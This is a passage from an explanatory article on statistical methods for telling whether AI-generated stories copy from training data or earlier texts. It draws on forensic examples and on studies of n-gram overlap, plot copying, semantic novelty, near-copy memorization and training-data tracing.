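Forensic examiners' results have a similar structure. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. A small number of examiners made most of the errors, so the researchers used a statistical model that allows each examiner a different error rate. They estimated a false-positive rate for bullets of 0.656%, with a 95% interval from 0.305% to 1.42%.

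For stories, an investigator can measure the uncertainty by resampling:

1. Draw 20 stories at random from the 20, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Form all the pairs, leaving out any that match a story with itself.
3. Recalculate the p-value.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and see how much the result varies.

Suppose one story accounts for seven of the nine long matches. About 36% of the resamples will leave it out. Without it, the original controls would have two long matches in 171 pairs, which gives a p-value of 3/172, or 1.7%. When a resample includes it twice, the p-value will be around 8%. The investigator should then report that the p-value could plausibly be anywhere from below 2% to above 8%. Resampling the pairs as though they were independent would give too narrow a range.

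Another option is to use each story only once. This gives ten separate pairs, but the p-value then can't be lower than 1/11, or about 9%, so the only real solution is to collect more stories.

#### What happens without a baseline

A British murder case from 1978 shows why the controls matter. *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (Coulthard, 2004) describes a police interview record that closely matched the confession of a suspect, Patrick Molloy. Every word in Molloy's statement also occurred in the interview record. Molloy said the interview had never happened and the police had written the record from his confession. The prosecution argued that he had told the same story twice, and the jury apparently accepted this.

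Nobody at the trial had evidence of how closely two honest accounts normally match. Brian Clifford, a psychologist, later tested people's memory of a 24-word utterance for a different appeal, and most could repeat no more than 30% to 40% of it word for word. Given a baseline like this, the overlap between Molloy's documents makes it far more likely that one came from the other, or both from a third.

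### When the source is the best of many candidates

The p-value of 0.05 holds only if the investigator had a reason to suspect the 1998 story before seeing the match. If someone searched 1,000 sea stories for the best match, about 50 of them would share seven words with the generated story by chance.

Comparing a text with many candidates can also make much rarer false matches likely. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, calculate the chance of at least one false match in n comparisons as 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the false-match rate for one comparison. If e is 0.001 and there are 1,000 candidates, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

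| False alarms per pair | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

VanderPlas and colleagues wrote about cut wires, which examiners try to match to a tool by the fine scratches on the cut surface. Comparing a 2-millimetre wire with both edges of a 15-millimetre blade involves at least 15 separate comparisons, because the wire can line up with many parts of the blade. With the 2% error rate they estimate from three earlier studies, the chance of at least one false match is about 26%. They also cite Brandon Mayfield, whom investigators wrongly accused over the 2004 Madrid train bombings. One cause was the size of the fingerprint database, which made it likely that some innocent person's prints would be unusually close to the print being searched. In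 a University of Nebraska-Lincoln article (2024), VanderPlas said that a larger search makes it easier to find both the right match and the wrong one.

The fair comparison for a generated story's best match is the best match of each control story in the same search. Suppose the generated story's longest match among 1,000 older stories is ten words, a length that only one unrelated pair in 1,000 reaches. The investigator takes 99 human stories of the same kind and finds the longest match for each among the same 1,000 candidates. If 60 of them also have a match of ten words or more, the p-value is (60 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.61, and the ten-word passage is unremarkable.

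Ranking a search against control searches works better than correcting the p-value for each pair. To keep the chance of any false hit below 10% with 1,000 candidates, each comparison would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. Showing a rate that low would take around 10,000 control pairs, while 99 control searches are enough for a p-value of 0.01. The 63% figure assumes that the candidates are independent, but stories in the same genre aren't, since a phrase that matches one may match several. The control searches have the same dependence, so the ranking accounts for it.

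Often the number of possible sources searched is unknown. A reader who notices that a story resembles a particular novel has in effect searched every book they remember. A web search for a story's phrases, like the one a student ran on the Commonwealth prize story, covers billions of pages. A tester can instead use one half of the story to find a suspected source and compare only the other half with it. The search then doesn't inflate the overlap measured in the second half, although the test would miss borrowing confined to the first half.

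Vanderplas and colleagues recommend that examiners report how many database entries they searched, how many close matches the search returned and how many they examined by hand. The same three numbers would let a critic judge a claim that a model's story derives from its training data. Anyone who generated 100 stories and published the most suspicious one should report that too.

### Giving rare phrases more weight

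Because length alone doesn't separate unusual passages from common phrases, an investigator can weight each shared phrase by its rarity in a large reference corpus. A common choice is:

weight = log₁₀(D / d)

Here D is the number of documents in the corpus and d is the number that contain the phrase. In a corpus of 900 million documents, a phrase found in nine million has a weight of 2 and a phrase found in 90 has a weight of 7, so one rare phrase counts for more than three common ones. If no document contains the phrase, d is set to 1 to avoid dividing by zero. Each match should count only once, at its full length, because the shorter phrases inside it aren't separate evidence.

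Forensic linguists use the same principle. Coulthard reports that the best evidence of plagiarism between two essays is often a set of words that each essay uses only once. Such words aren't central to the topic, so two writers have little reason to choose the same ones.

He illustrates this with a story by an 11-year-old girl in which the style changes abruptly when a character asks about a "glorious sound which so thrills the ear". Searching the web for "flashing" and "clear", two words from a later line, gave more than half a million results. Adding two more pairs of words from the story cut this to 360, and the first 13 were all copies of W. H. Auden's poem "O What Is That Sound". The story and the poem share the nine words "light I see flashing so clear over the distance", which are common individually but rarely found together.

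A rare combination can still mislead if the comparison texts are of the wrong kind. When the FBI investigated the Unabomber, an American mail bomber, it compared his 35,000-word manifesto with an article found in the suspect's cabin. A linguist for the defence picked out twelve shared words and phrases, such as "clearly" and "in practice", that anyone arguing a case might use. The FBI found about three million web documents that contained at least one of them but only 69 that contained all twelve, and all 69 were copies of the manifesto. This is strong evidence that people combine ordinary words in individual ways. However, the combination is rare partly because most web pages are shorter than the manifesto and so have less room for all twelve.

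The best corpus for measuring a phrase's rarity is a set of texts by people who could plausibly have written it. Johnson and Wright (2014), in *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution*, used 63,369 emails by 176 employees of the energy company Enron, so they could check whether a phrase was particular to one person or common across the office. Rarity is harder to judge in translations. Turell points out in *Textual kidnapping revisited* that every translation of a novel tends to resemble the original, and therefore the other translations. A phrase that is extremely rare on the web may appear in most of them because it is a natural translation of the original wording.

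An investigator who weights the overlap score still has to calculate the same weighted score for the control pairs and rank the suspected pair among them. Otherwise an unusual place name that two sea stories share because of their setting could look like proof of copying.

### Whether the test could have found anything

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects borrowing when borrowing has happened. An investigator measures it with positive controls, which are texts known to be borrowed. Suppose only 5% of unrelated pairs share a passage of eight words or more, so the investigator sets the threshold at eight words. The investigator then asks a model to retell 50 stories with new names and settings, and compares each retelling with its original. If only ten retellings share eight or more consecutive words with the original, the test's power against this kind of borrowing is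 20%.

With power that low, a negative result is weak evidence of originality. Suppose the chance of borrowing seemed to be 50% before the test. The test gives a negative result for 80% of borrowed stories and 95% of original ones, so the chance of borrowing after a negative result is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or 46%. With a power of 95%, the same result would cut the chance to 5%. Even with the weak test, a positive result would raise the chance from 50% to 80%, because borrowed stories test positive four times as often as original ones.

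Firearms researchers also distinguish false matches from missed ones. Monson and colleagues measured both on bullets whose origin they knew, and examiners missed 2.87% of the true matches. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* that a technique with few errors may still be poor at reaching correct decisions, since examiners can avoid errors by calling a comparison inconclusive. An overlap test with a very high threshold has a similar weakness, because it almost never flags an original story but also misses most of the borrowed ones.

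A test's power depends on the measure as well as the threshold. In the openings Coulthard quotes from three student essays, A and B share a run of twelve words, but C shares no run of more than three words with either. A test for shared passages of five words or more would therefore not flag C. Coulthard still considers it derivative because it shares so much vocabulary with the others. The three essays had 72 different vocabulary words in common in their first 500 words, while three essays from the same batch by students who hadn't colluded had only 13, most of them central to the topic. This compares only two sets of three essays, but Coulthard also cites more extensive tests in which shared vocabulary separated derivative essays from independent ones.

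Correcting for a large search reduces the test's power further, because a match must be longer to stand out. For the lighthouse story, a shared passage might need to be twelve words long to be convincing after a search of 1,000 candidates, but only eight if a reader had named the 1998 story in advance. An investigator who plans a wide search therefore has to run the positive controls with the higher threshold, and may find that the test detects little except direct copying.

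## What overlap tests miss when text is assembled from many sources

Ranking a suspected pair among control pairs works best when a text takes a lot from one source. If a story combines short pieces from many sources, no single source may contribute enough to stand out from the controls. Researchers have tried to detect such borrowing by pooling matches across many books, or by comparing plots and meanings instead of wording. These methods find borrowing that pairwise tests miss, but they raise more false alarms.

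### How a mosaic passes a pairwise test

Suppose a generated story contains the sentence "The harbour smelled of diesel and her father's old coat hung behind the kitchen door as if he might still come home before the tide". Its 25 words split into five phrases of five words, and each phrase also appears in a different novel. One novel has "the harbour smelled of diesel" and another has "and her father's old coat".

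| Sentence compared with | Longest shared passage | Trigram containment | Coverage, minimum five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the novels | 5 words | 3/23 (13%) | 5/25 (20%) |
| All five novels together | 5 words | 15/23 (65%) | 25/25 (100%) |

Suppose the story continues like this for 1,000 words, taking one five-word phrase from each of 200 novels. Each novel supplies 0.5% of the story. Liu and colleagues found that one novel covers 0.9% of an unrelated novel on average, with a standard deviation of 0.56 percentage points, so an extra half a point is hard to notice. The longest shared passage is five words, which is also within the range expected by chance, roughly four to eight words for a short story and a novel using the formula in the previous section. An investigator who tested the story against each novel separately would find nothing unusual, although every word came from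 one of them.

Coverage would reveal the borrowing if the story used fewer sources. With only ten novels, each would supply 20 phrases and cover 10% of the story, far above the level expected by chance, though the longest shared passage would still be five words. Going by Liu and colleagues' figures, a novel has to supply more than roughly 1.1% of a story to raise its coverage two standard deviations above the average. No novel can do so if 90 or more contribute equally.

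Small wording changes make a mosaic even harder to detect. If the story had "the harbour reeked of diesel" and a similar swap in each of the other phrases, coverage would be zero even with all the novels pooled. Only a search that accepts near-verbatim matches, such as the paraphrase matching in DJ Search, could find the borrowed phrases.

### Why ordinary writing looks like a mosaic too

Pooling sources can make original writing look copied, because all writers reuse short phrases. In Lu, Liu and colleagues' comparison of plots, 52% of the words written by people were in runs of at least five words that also occur in a sample of Dolma. Phrases like "as if he might still" are probably in thousands of books. A novelist who had read none of the five novels could write the harbour sentence, and a search of enough books would still find matches for most of it.

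High pooled coverage is therefore evidence of borrowing only if it exceeds the pooled coverage of comparable human stories searched against the same books. Even then, the story may just be more formulaic than the controls. Counting only phrases that are rare elsewhere should help.

### Rare expressions in bestselling fiction

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, a July 2026 study of self-published Amazon fiction, applied this idea to whole novels. The researchers collected the full text and daily sales figures of 14,419 genre-fiction e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026. The commercial detector Pangram divided each book into short windows and labelled each one as human-written or not. The researchers counted a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25% of its windows.

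The researchers then compared three groups of 200 books: the highest-earning books with substantial AI text, the highest-earning books with no flagged text, and fiction that had won or been nominated for awards such as the Booker and Pulitzer prizes.

Any run of five or more words in a book counted as a rare expression if it occurred in one to five other volumes in the Google Books index and nowhere in a 4.7-trillion-token snapshot of the web. Coverage is the share of a book's words that lie inside at least one rare expression.

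Suppose "the harbour smelled of diesel" and "come home before the tide" in the harbour sentence each occur in two books and nowhere online, while the other three phrases are common. Ten of the 25 words count, so coverage is 40%. Common phrases don't count, and neither does wording that occurs in no other book, so a novel could get a low score by being full of clichés or by being highly original.

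| Books, ranked by revenue | Substantial AI text | No AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 in each group | 45.0% | 37.7% |
| Top 100 in each group | 43.2% | 37.6% |
| Top 200 in each group | 41.6% | 37.2% |

The award-winning and nominated books averaged 19.1%. The two human-written groups therefore differ by 18.1 percentage points, about four times the 4.4-point gap between human-written and AI-heavy bestsellers.

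The 4.4-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹³), but it wouldn't help much in judging a single book. With 200 books in each group, that p-value implies a standard deviation of roughly 5.7 points within each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random bestseller with substantial AI text would score higher than a random one without it about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ.

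Among the AI-heavy bestsellers, coverage rose by 7.6 points for each tenfold increase in revenue. Among the books with no AI text, it rose by 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. However, the evidence that the two slopes differ is weaker (p = 0.063), so it isn't clear that only AI-heavy books show this pattern.

### What else could produce the gap

The comparison depends on the detector sorting the books correctly. In the validation results the study cites, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of machine-written ones. Scattered mistakes at that rate would almost never flag a quarter of a novel, but a systematic bias is harder to rule out. If the detector tends to mistake formulaic prose for machine writing, it would move the most formulaic human books into the AI group. Those books may also contain the most recycled phrases, which could make the gap between the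 groups look larger than it is. However, up to three-quarters of a book in the AI group may be human-written, which could hide part of the gap.

Genre matters because romance and fantasy novels reuse the same scenes and gestures. Both groups of bestsellers come from the same market, but the comparison of their averages doesn't adjust for genre. The researchers did adjust for genre when they studied revenue, and the slope was still steeper for AI-heavy books. The award-winning books come from a different market, and Ai2 calls them a reference point, not a market-matched control, so the 22.5-point gap between them and the AI-heavy bestsellers can't be attributed to AI.

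The web search may also have lowered the award winners' scores. The study excluded each tested book from the Google Books index but describes no such step for the web snapshot. If a copy of a prize-winning novel is online, every phrase in it occurs on the web, so none can count as rare. Pirated copies and long excerpts are probably easier to find for famous novels than for recent self-published ones. If the search often matched award winners to their own text, the true figure for them could be well above 19.1%.

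The Google Books index may also contain other AI-written books. Two novels by the same model could share an unusual simile because the model favours it, even if no human author ever used it. The study sets no date limit on the books that can supply a match, and notes that distinctive wording doesn't have to be human-written. Restricting the index to books published before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would remove most such matches. If the gap remained, it would be much better evidence that AI-heavy books reuse language from human ones.

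Some rare expressions are also ordinary phrases with unusual words added. One of the study's examples is "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". Its last five words are a cliché, but the whole expression is rare, so all nine words count. The measure excludes all borrowing from the web, so it would ignore a phrase taken from fan fiction, like the one a student traced from the Commonwealth prize story.

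The researchers accept that their measure can show only that a book's wording overlaps with that of earlier or later books, not that it was copied from a particular title. Tuhin Chakrabarty, the first author, went further in Ai2's account of the work, saying that a phrase absent from the web but found in a few books was, with some confidence, "taken from books". This is hard to accept as a general rule, because by the same reasoning 37.2% of the text in the human-written bestsellers would have been taken from other books.

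### Stories that share a plot but not a sentence

A writer can also borrow a plot without reusing any phrases. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measured this separately from the copying of sentences. To test for copied sentences, they gave models 200 words from a novel and compared the next 50 words with the original. They counted an output as literal copying if its ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest common subsequence, was above 0.8.

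For plots, they used study-guide summaries of 118 novels still under copyright. GPT-4 turned each summary into a list of about 20 main events, and the researchers extracted the characters' names. They then gave a model the opening of a story based on one event and told it to write an original story. A smaller model checked which of the listed events occurred in that story. An output counted as event copying if it passed a threshold of five events, and as character copying if it passed a threshold of three characters, not counting any named in the prompt.

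| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with n-gram blocking | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The columns come from different prompts and partly different books, so their figures don't show which type of copying is more common. Comparing rows is more informative. The n-gram blocking in the third row rejects any next word that would complete an n-gram from the protected text. It removed nearly all the literal copying but left the copying of events and characters almost unchanged, and an overlap test would have missed what remained.

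Further training to follow instructions can have a similar effect. In Mixtral 8x7B, it cut literal copying from 1.0% to 0.1%, while event copying rose from 1.3% to 2.0%. But in Llama 3 70B, it reduced all three types of copying.

Event matching can also raise false alarms. When people checked a sample of the results, they agreed with 68% of the events that the program had marked as present, compared with 93% of the characters. The threshold is five events, so one mistaken match isn't enough to flag a story. Llama 2 7B reached that threshold in only 0.2% of its stories, so the program's mistakes alone rarely produce a false alarm.

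The shared plot could still be a coincidence. A murder mystery usually has a body, a false suspect and a confession, and a family saga may well include a Jack, a Mary and a Tom. Chen and colleagues didn't ask people to write from the same openings, so nobody knows how often a human writer would pass the thresholds by chance.

### Plots that models repeat among themselves

Even an unusual plot element may come from a model's habits rather than from a particular novel. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short Franz Kafka story in which a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. In the original, the policeman says "Give it up!" and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that ending. In 50, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

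To measure such repetition, the researchers divide a story into short segments. They cut the story off after each segment and have a model write 20 alternative continuations from that point. GPT-4 then judges whether each continuation contains a plot element like the one in the segment being scored, ignoring details such as names. If p(i, j) is the share of continuations written after segment j that echo segment i, the score of segment i is:

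SG(i) = −[λ · ln p(i, 1) + λ² · ln p(i, 2) + … ] / [λ + λ² + … ]

The sums run over every cut-off point before segment i, and λ is 0.9, so earlier cut-off points count slightly more. If half of the continuations written after segment 1 and 80% of those written after segment 2 echo segment 3, its score is (0.9 × 0.69 + 0.81 × 0.22) / 1.71, or about 0.47. In one human-written story in the paper, the twist at the end scores 13.82, while an earlier segment in which a crowd grows curious scores 3.00.

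The test covered 50 Reddit stories, 50 summaries of television episodes, and versions that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same openings. Human plots scored significantly higher than the models' plots. Llama 3's stories scored only 0.6 points higher for the television summaries and 1.6 points higher for the Reddit stories when they were compared with GPT-4's continuations instead of Llama 3's own, while the gap between people and Llama 3 was more than 6 points. This suggests that the two models tend to produce the same plot elements.

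Xu and colleagues also compared their GPT-4 judge with other similarity measures on 20 pairs of plot segments that four people had rated. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings, compared with 0.23 for a measure of n-gram diversity and 0.46 for one based on ROUGE-L. The sample was small and the raters agreed only fairly well, but the result suggests that n-gram scores are a poor guide to whether two plots are alike.

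For a dispute about one story, the useful part of this method is the set of alternative continuations. If a generated story and a novel both have a policeman who recommends the second left, the match is less striking once we know that half of all continuations include it. However, a frequent echo doesn't rule out borrowing, because a model that has memorized a novel's plot may repeat it in every continuation. Xu and colleagues warn that, as models memorize longer texts, their score will work only on stories that were not in the training data. The method also has no human-written continuations to compare with the model's 20, and some of the echoes may be choices that most people would make too, such as a policeman giving directions.

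### When nobody can name the source

Comparing plots requires a candidate source, and rewording makes that source hard to find. Research proposals are a good test case because an expert can match a proposed method to the paper that first described it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 machine-written research documents. The researchers generated 36 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other 14 were examples that earlier studies had published to show what such systems could do.

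The experts gave a score of 5 if the method corresponded step by step to one or two earlier papers, and a 4 if much of it combined two or three earlier works. A score of 4 describes mosaic composition with ideas in place of phrases. The experts gave 18 of the documents (36%) a 4 or 5. The researchers then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases (24% of all the documents). They couldn't reach every author, so some of the remaining claims may also be right.

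In one confirmed case, a proposal described building a "resonance graph" from several answers to a question. An earlier paper described the same step using the term "weighted adjacency matrix". The proposal's other steps also matched the paper's, but were worded differently. Turnitin, a commercial text-matching service that many universities use, didn't find the original paper in any of the confirmed cases.

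Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 known papers to test automatic detection. When GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet received both the disguised proposal and its source, each recognised the plagiarism about 89% of the time. When the models had to find the source themselves through an academic search engine, the rates fell to 69% and 51%. Turnitin and the research assistant OpenScholar detected none of the 36 proposals they were tested on. Finding the source was harder than recognising the resemblance, and this is likely also true for a reworded story whose source nobody suspects.

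These results may include false alarms, and the study can't measure how many. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, and in four cases the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by two points or more. The study didn't put any human-written proposals through the same process, although many of those would also combine two or three earlier methods. The automatic test included only plagiarised proposals, so a program that labelled everything "plagiarised" would have scored 100%.

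### Searching by meaning

A search based on meaning can look for reworded sources even when no one suspects a particular source. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues built such a search for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data (*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, 2025). A separate program converts each passage to a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They measure a text's novelty as the distance between its embedding and the nearest one in the training data.

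The search has three stages:

1. It retrieves the 100 training passages whose embeddings are closest to the generated text.
2. It divides the text and those passages into smaller pieces, from 50 to 500 tokens long, and compares them more precisely, keeping the highest similarity for each piece of the text.
3. It divides each result by the median similarity for human writing of the same kind that isn't in the training data.

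If a generated piece scores 0.66 and the human median is 0.60, its calibrated similarity is 0.66/0.60 = 1.1, meaning it is 10% more similar to the training data than typical human writing is. The human median serves as the baseline, like the chance floor in a word-matching test.

When SmolLM models continued a 1,000-token human text, their output was about as close to the training data as the human writing was, and SmolLM2's was slightly closer. Text that the models wrote without a prompt was even closer, including in long passages where few exact n-grams would match. Merrill and colleagues had similarly found longer exact matches in their largest model's unprompted output than in human text. But SmolLM's largest version has only 1.7 billion parameters, and the human writing came from Reddit and scientific papers, so the study doesn't show how a large model's fiction would score.

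The method finds paraphrases that n-gram searches miss, but it also counts any familiar statement as reuse. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, a SmolLM2 model gave a short answer that it "is not harmful". The answer got a calibrated similarity of 4.88, meaning it scored as nearly five times closer to the training data than the median human answer, probably because many web pages make the same point. A version trained to follow instructions warned of a blockage and got 0.51. Mathematical answers also scored as less novel, since there are only so many ways to write a correct solution. Two stories about a lonely lighthouse keeper could look alike for a similar reason.

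Nonsense causes the opposite mistake, because it looks novel when it resembles nothing in the training data. To limit this, Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers in their question tests and checked a sample of the open-ended texts for coherence. They also warn against using the scores to make claims about a text's origin or about copyright.

### Learning a passage from its near-copies

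Near-copies matter during training as well as in the search for a source. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, showed that a model can memorize a passage by seeing several altered versions of it. They call this mosaic memory, which differs from mosaic composition in that all the pieces come from versions of one passage.

The researchers wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and added some of them, each with a set of altered copies, to the training data of small models. They then tested how well the probabilities a model gave to a passage revealed whether it had been in the training data. Repeating the experiment with exact copies let them express the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one.

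| Change made to each copy | Effect, as a share of an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrased by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore added more to memorization than one exact copy. The paraphrases added less, and their effect depended on how much of the original wording they kept. Those by GPT-4o shared an average of 29 four-token runs with the original, while those by Llama 3 8B shared about eight. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random, which damages the meaning, still had a larger effect (0.43) than any of the paraphrases, so the models were mostly memorizing wording rather than meaning.

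That result need not conflict with the evidence that models reproduce plots without the wording, because the experiments are quite different. Shilov and colleagues used small models and artificial test passages that appeared nowhere else, while the novels in the plot test are famous enough to have study guides. The training data probably contains many summaries and reviews of each novel, so a model could learn the plot from them without memorizing any page of the book.

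Altered copies are common in real training data. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an early version of the work, found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences examined in the Pile had at least one other copy with no more than four tokens replaced. The later study took 100 sequences that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. Based on a scan of 5% of the data, it estimated that each sequence had on average about 4,000 additional near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many of these near-copies come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French villages that differ only in the name and a few facts.

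Deleting repeated 50-token runs, as is usual, leaves many of these near-copies in place. About 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each sequence remained. The selected sequences were unusually repetitive, so a typical sentence from a novel would have far fewer. But proverbs, fairy-tale openings and famous lines also circulate in many slightly different versions. A model may learn such a line from all of them and write a version that matches none exactly. The longest passage shared with any one page would then understate how much the line derives from the training data, and removing that page might not change what the model writes.

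## Testing whether the training data caused the match

Suppose a model's lighthouse story and a human-written story from 1998 both contain the words "the lamp went round all night and nobody came to thank it". No control pair shares a passage that long, so the match is probably not a coincidence. But the match alone can't show that the model would have written something different without the 1998 story in its training data.

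The match could have other explanations. Both stories may quote an older text, the sentence may have spread through reviews and quotation sites, or the wording may have come from the prompt. The 1998 story may also have been missing from the training data, perhaps because it appeared in a magazine that nobody scanned.

An investigator can look for older texts and read everything the model received, including any files or developer instructions that the user didn't see. Testing is harder when a sentence has been widely quoted. If fifty web pages quote it, the model's sentence may derive from the author's work but not from any one document, so the investigator has to decide whether to test for a link to the work or to a particular document.

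### Where else the phrase appears

The easiest check is to search for the matching phrase in a web snapshot and an index of books. Ai2 gives the example "the warmth of his touch seeped through the thin fabric of her dress". If part of that line occurs in a few books and nowhere in the web snapshot, it is more closely associated with books than with the web. Ai2 adds that this doesn't prove where the phrase originated or who wrote it.

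The search still helps narrow down how a phrase could have reached the model. If the lamp sentence occurs only in the 1998 story, there are few other routes. If it occurs on fifty pages, the model very probably saw it, but no single page is likely to have mattered much. A web snapshot also leaves out deleted and paywalled pages, so a phrase that seems to exist only in books may once have been online. Tuhin Chakrabarty's group, which ran the rare-expression study of bestselling fiction, is now trying to find where copyrighted books surfaced on the web. This could help show whether a model learned a snippet from a pirated copy or a leaked manuscript.

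A match of this kind can prove very little. One phrase from the Commonwealth prize story, "sour tang of fermenting", resembles a line on a fan-fiction website. If the prize's organisers were right that no winner used AI, the match did not come from a model's training data.

### Before and after the training cutoff

Aerni and colleagues used the training cutoff to separate memorization from the stock phrases of news writing. They wrote 20 prompts asking for articles about real events from before the models' training cutoff, and 20 about later events. The share of the output that fell within matches of at least fifty characters was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Stock phrases can appear in both kinds of article, so they account for only about half of the overlap in the articles on earlier events.

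Memorization may not explain all of the other half, though. The web collection the researchers searched ends in March 2022, so it can contain reports of the earlier events but not the later ones. Someone who had never read those reports could still match them by stating where and when a hurricane made landfall, while an article about a later hurricane has no reports to match. Having people write about the same events would show how much this matters.

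In a dispute about a single text, an investigator can compare versions of a model by giving each the same prompt many times. Suppose the suspected source is a novel from 2025. If a version whose training data ended in 2024 writes the disputed sentence, the novel probably isn't the cause, unless an excerpt was online earlier. If only the newer version writes it, this suggests the novel is the cause, but the evidence is weaker because developers change many other things between versions. This comparison is impossible for the 1998 story, since every modern language model was trained after it appeared.

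### Searching the model's real training data

When the training data is available, an investigator can check whether the suspected source is in it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for Ai2's open Olmo models. For the largest of them, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, which is everything the model was trained on. It runs on infini-gram and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response of 450 tokens. It works as follows:

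1. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the response that also occur in the training data. A run can't start or stop in the middle of a word, or continue past a full stop or line break.
2. It keeps the runs that are least likely to occur by chance, about one for every 20 tokens in the response. To judge this, it multiplies together how frequent each token is in the training data.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each run, choosing at random if there are more.
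4. It merges overlapping runs, and combines passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the prompt and response and gives rare words more weight.

Step 2 can rank a short phrase of unusual words above a long phrase of common ones. If each word in a six-word phrase makes up 2% of the training data, multiplying their frequencies gives 0.02⁶, or about 6 in 100 billion. Three words that each make up one in 100,000 give one in a million billion, so the three-word phrase ranks higher. The developers first tried keeping the longest runs, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

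The other steps limit what a match can show about a source. If 10,000 documents contain a phrase, the user sees at most ten of them. BM25 then ranks those by how closely their vocabulary resembles the conversation, which is weak evidence of which document the model learned the phrase from. Because of the rule about line breaks, a copied stanza appears as several separate lines.

A search of the training data can show that it contains a source, but not that the source affected the output. In one example, an Olmo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace matched the phrase to fan fiction about hobbits. But Bilbo Baggins says this line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction was probably quoting it too, and the model could have learned it from many other pages. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to assume that the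 retrieved documents caused the output.

An exact search can also miss the true source when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke the match and left short fragments that many documents share. A story that copies a scene but renames its characters could cause the same problem.

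### Estimating a document's influence

The *influence* of a document on a response is how much the response would change if the model were trained without that document. Researchers estimate it without retraining by using *influence functions*. These use gradients. A text's gradient is a list that shows how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its errors in predicting that text. The estimate is:

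I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training document, q is the generated text, and g(z) and g(q) are their gradients. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. Dividing by H emphasizes weight changes that would barely affect the rest of what the model has learned.

Suppose a model has only two weights and H is left out. If the generated sentence has the gradient (2, −1) and the 1998 story has (3, −2), the score is 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−2) = 8. The two gradients point in similar directions, so training on the story made the sentence easier to predict. A cookery page with the gradient (−1, 1) scores −3, so it made the sentence slightly harder to predict. Real models have billions of weights, so H is far too large to calculate exactly, and methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

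#### Whether influential documents share wording

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 prompts and responses, once by BM25, which measures shared words, and once by estimated influence. For a one-billion-parameter version of Ai2's OLMo 2, the two rankings had only 11% of their top 100 documents in common. Unrelated rankings would have 0.1% in common, so shared wording is a clue to influence but a poor guide to which documents influenced a response most.

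Of the 100 documents that shared the most wording with a response, 34% were among the 1,000 most influential. For a question about opening locked doors, the document ranked third for wording was about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, and it ranked 9,772nd for influence. Only 28% of the 100 most influential documents were among the 1,000 with the most shared wording, so an investigator who looks only at matching words will miss many influential documents. BM25 counts shared words in any order, so the study doesn't show how influence relates to long shared passages.

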